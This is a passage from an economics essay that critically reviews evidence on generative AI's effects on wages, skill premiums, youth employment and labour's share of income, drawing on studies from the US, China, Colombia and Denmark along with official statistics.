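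He and colleagues conclude that AI has broken the link between technology and the skill premium. Their evidence that wages fell is better than their evidence about skill. When they tested whether wages fell more in jobs that required more education, the estimate was in that direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.178). Another result on education looks stronger, but it comes from simple correlations, and the same table implies that one more standard deviation of required schooling is associated with more than three times the pay, which is hard to believe. They also counted adverts with no educational requirement as asking for zero years of schooling. An employer who stopped asking for a bachelor's degree would therefore seem to have lowered the requirement by 16 years, even if the same people applied.

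Adverts also show the pay offered for vacancies, not what existing workers earn. If firms in the exposed districts stopped advertising for senior engineers but kept advertising for receptionists, average advertised pay would drop without anyone's salary changing. Wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods had peaked in 2021, the year the crackdown began. To control for the crackdown, He and colleagues use each neighbourhood's share of technology jobs, but those are largely the same jobs that AI affects, so the effects of AI and the crackdown are hard to separate.

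Espinal Maya (2026), by contrast, concludes from Colombian data that AI increases inequality. *Augmented Human Capital* used an AI model to score 18,796 work tasks by how much AI could help a person do them, then matched the scores to a 2024 household survey of 105,517 workers. People in occupations with high scores earned more where AI adoption was high, and this premium was 19 times larger for workers at the 90th percentile of pay than for those at the 10th.

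Espinal Maya estimated AI adoption for each combination of industry and occupation group because the survey did not ask whether people used AI. The estimate combines the share of workers in formal employment, average education, average income and the share working for large firms, with income making up a fifth of the measure. "AI adoption" in this study therefore largely means well-paid, educated people in big formal companies, where analysts and managers unsurprisingly do especially well. They probably did in 2015 too, and a survey from a single year can't show whether AI changed anything. Some key coefficients also differ between the tables and the text. The study describes how pay varies in Colombia but offers almost no evidence about AI's effect on it.

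### Young workers and the first job

A firm that needs fewer people may stop hiring long before it cuts anyone's pay, so employment matters as well as wages. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to generative AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to people of the same age in less exposed work. They revised the figure to 16% a few months later. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable loss, and pay changed much less than employment.

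The comparison within firms tests whether, for example, a company that employed both young programmers and young warehouse staff cut back more on the programmers in the same month. A general hiring freeze can't produce that result, but something that made young programmers less attractive to every employer could. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, mentions research attributing most of the slowdown in youth hiring to working from home, which makes beginners harder to train and supervise. The jobs people can do from home are mostly the ones AI can help with, so both explanations predict losses in much the same jobs.

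Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger looked at firms instead of occupations in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using résumés and job adverts from about 285,000 American companies. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for people to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other companies, while senior employment did not. The adopters mostly hired fewer junior staff and rarely dismissed those they had.

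They also found that graduates of middle-ranking universities lost more than graduates of the best and the weakest. University rank is a rough proxy for test scores, and the hiring research has no closer measure of ability. The pattern fits neither Murray's forecast nor Bruenig's. However, only a small minority of companies count as adopters, and a company that advertises for AI specialists may also be reorganising for other reasons, or may have hired too many juniors during the 2021 boom.

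Denmark is the main counterexample. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied Danish pay records and found no effect on earnings. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that the study could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Leigh cites the pair's further finding that young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too, but that the firms that adopted chatbots are not driving the fall. If chatbots were replacing beginners, those firms should have cut back most.

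This is good evidence against the simplest account, but it does not settle the question for the United States. A Danish firm whose staff use chatbots has changed much less than an American firm that hires specialists to rebuild its operations around AI. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't also misses any effect on both. If AI makes copywriting cheap, a copywriter's pay may fall whether or not her own employer uses it. So the Danish result and the fall in the American return to schooling could both be correct.

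Newer figures are just as divided. He and colleagues cite a 2026 study from the AI company Anthropic that found a 14% drop in hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds, and an International Monetary Fund report that found a premium for AI skills but a 3.6% fall in entry-level hiring. Leigh cites an Australian government report that found entry-level employment had mostly held up. IANS's *US* (2026) quotes Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, as saying in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement of workers by AI" so far. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) adds that he also saw signs of AI replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones.

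If beginners can't get first jobs, the return to ability could fall in a way that wage studies don't record. A good student who takes shop work because software firms won't hire her isn't counted among programmers, whose average pay may rise if firms now hire only the best beginners. A comparison of people within occupations, like the one by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, won't show that her pay is low because she couldn't get a programming job.

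Levy Yeyati and colleagues warn that choosier hiring could distort their early-career results. But better-selected beginners should earn more, which would narrow the pay gap between them and people a few years ahead. The gap widened instead, so choosier hiring is more likely to have hidden part of the widening than to have caused it.

### Labour's share of income

If AI does work that people used to do, some of the money may go to shareholders instead of other workers. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income that the economy generates. The year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which that share is below half, as Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) describes it. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's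 Growing Economy* (2026) calls it the first since records began in 1929, but the official figures show that the share was also below half in 1929 itself.

| Period | Pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5% |
| 1970 (the peak) | 58.4% |
| 2000 | 56.6% |
| 2014 | 52.2% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2025 | 50.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% |

The figures up to 2014 come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), and those for 2022 and 2025 come from the updated 2026 release. The share has fallen by 8.8 percentage points since 1970. AI cannot have caused most of that decline, because 6.7 points of it had happened by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had been available for only a month. AI could have contributed to the roughly two-point drop since then, which has been unusually fast.

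The bureau may also revise its latest figure, for the third quarter of 2026. Between the two releases, it lowered its estimate for 2024 from 51.9% to 51.4%. An upward revision of the same size would put the latest figure back above 50%.

Pay can rise even as its share of total income falls. If total income grows by 6% in a year and pay by 4%, pay's share drops from 50.9% to 49.9%. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, reports that corporate profits rose by 9% in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

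Only part of the gross domestic income that isn't employees' pay goes to rich shareholders. The rest includes the earnings of the self-employed, rent, interest, taxes on production and depreciation (the wear on buildings and equipment). Pay's share therefore falls when an employee leaves to freelance for the same money. It also falls when a company invests in computer chips that last five years instead of a warehouse that lasts forty, because depreciation goes up, although nobody receives depreciation as income. Chief executives' salaries count as pay, so the share can stay level while pay becomes much more unequal.

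The other official measure has fallen further. It covers businesses but not government, and it estimates how much of self-employed people's income is pay for their work. Labor's share on this measure was 63.9% in early 2000, and *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. It reached 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that goes back to 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Most of this fall also came before generative AI.

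Labour's share equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of that unit. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% while labour costs per unit fell by 0.7%. Hourly pay must therefore have grown by about 2.9%. Unless firms cut prices by at least as much as unit labour costs fell, labour's share fell even though hourly pay rose. Productivity figures are too erratic for a single quarter to show whether AI was responsible.

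Machines have reduced labour's share before. In AAP's *AI risks deepening divide between investors and workers*, the economist Gianni La Cava points to Australian banks, which cut their wage bill in the 1990s and 2000s by replacing many tellers with cash machines. AI might also lower labour's share without replacing any workers. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centres is crowding out investment in housing and manufacturing. Data centres cost a great deal but employ very few people, so moving money into them from factories reduces the demand for labour, regardless of how good the AI turns out to be.

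### Narrower pay gaps and richer owners

Leigh, an Australian government minister and former professor of economics, argues that AI could reduce inequality in pay but increase inequality in total income. AI lets a junior accountant catch up with a senior one, but each task it takes over also moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who are already richer.

If AI narrows pay gaps but also reduces labour's share of income, the effect on the richest households' share of total income depends on the size of each change. Suppose that labour receives 60% of all income in a hypothetical economy, and that the richest tenth of households get 30% of the pay and 70% of the income from capital. They then receive 46% of total income. If AI reduces their share of pay to 28% and labour's share stays at 60%, their share of total income falls to about 45%. If labour's share also drops to 55%, their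 share of total income rises to about 47%. The break-even point is a labour share of about 57%, so a fall of about three points offsets the narrower pay gaps.

Leigh relies on a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, and the higher returns compound. Who benefits depends on how readily people save more when returns rise. If a slightly higher return leads people to save much more, firms build machines until the return falls back to its earlier level, and workers eventually benefit from cheaper goods and better equipment. If savings respond slowly, the return stays high for decades and the owners of wealth keep much of the gain. Leigh also worries that most firms rent AI from a handful of suppliers, who could charge for it like the owners of a toll road, whereas factories bought their own electric motors.

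Competition is the best reason to doubt this last step. According to Reuters, Barr said that AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", much as the internet did, which would give small businesses access to skills they could never afford to hire. He did not predict that outcome, and warned that a few winning companies might take most of the gains instead. But IANS reports that he thought competition had kept access fairly broad so far. If suppliers compete hard, the savings go mainly to customers through lower prices, and a firm that replaces its clerks with AI soon loses the extra profit once its rivals do the same.

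Krugman calls a simple picture of workers against capitalists misleading, because both classes are so varied. Shareholders in a translation agency or a software firm could lose their whole investment to the same technology that enriches shareholders in a chip maker. Many employees also hold shares through their pensions, although a typical pension is small compared with the holdings of the rich.

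The first half of Leigh's argument is less secure than it looks, because it rests mostly on experiments in which weaker workers increased their output. Leigh says pay gaps will narrow only if those gains lead to larger raises for less experienced workers. American wage data show a lower return to schooling, as he would expect, but they also show beginners falling further behind mid-career workers. Young accountants who are not hired also cannot catch up through higher output at work.
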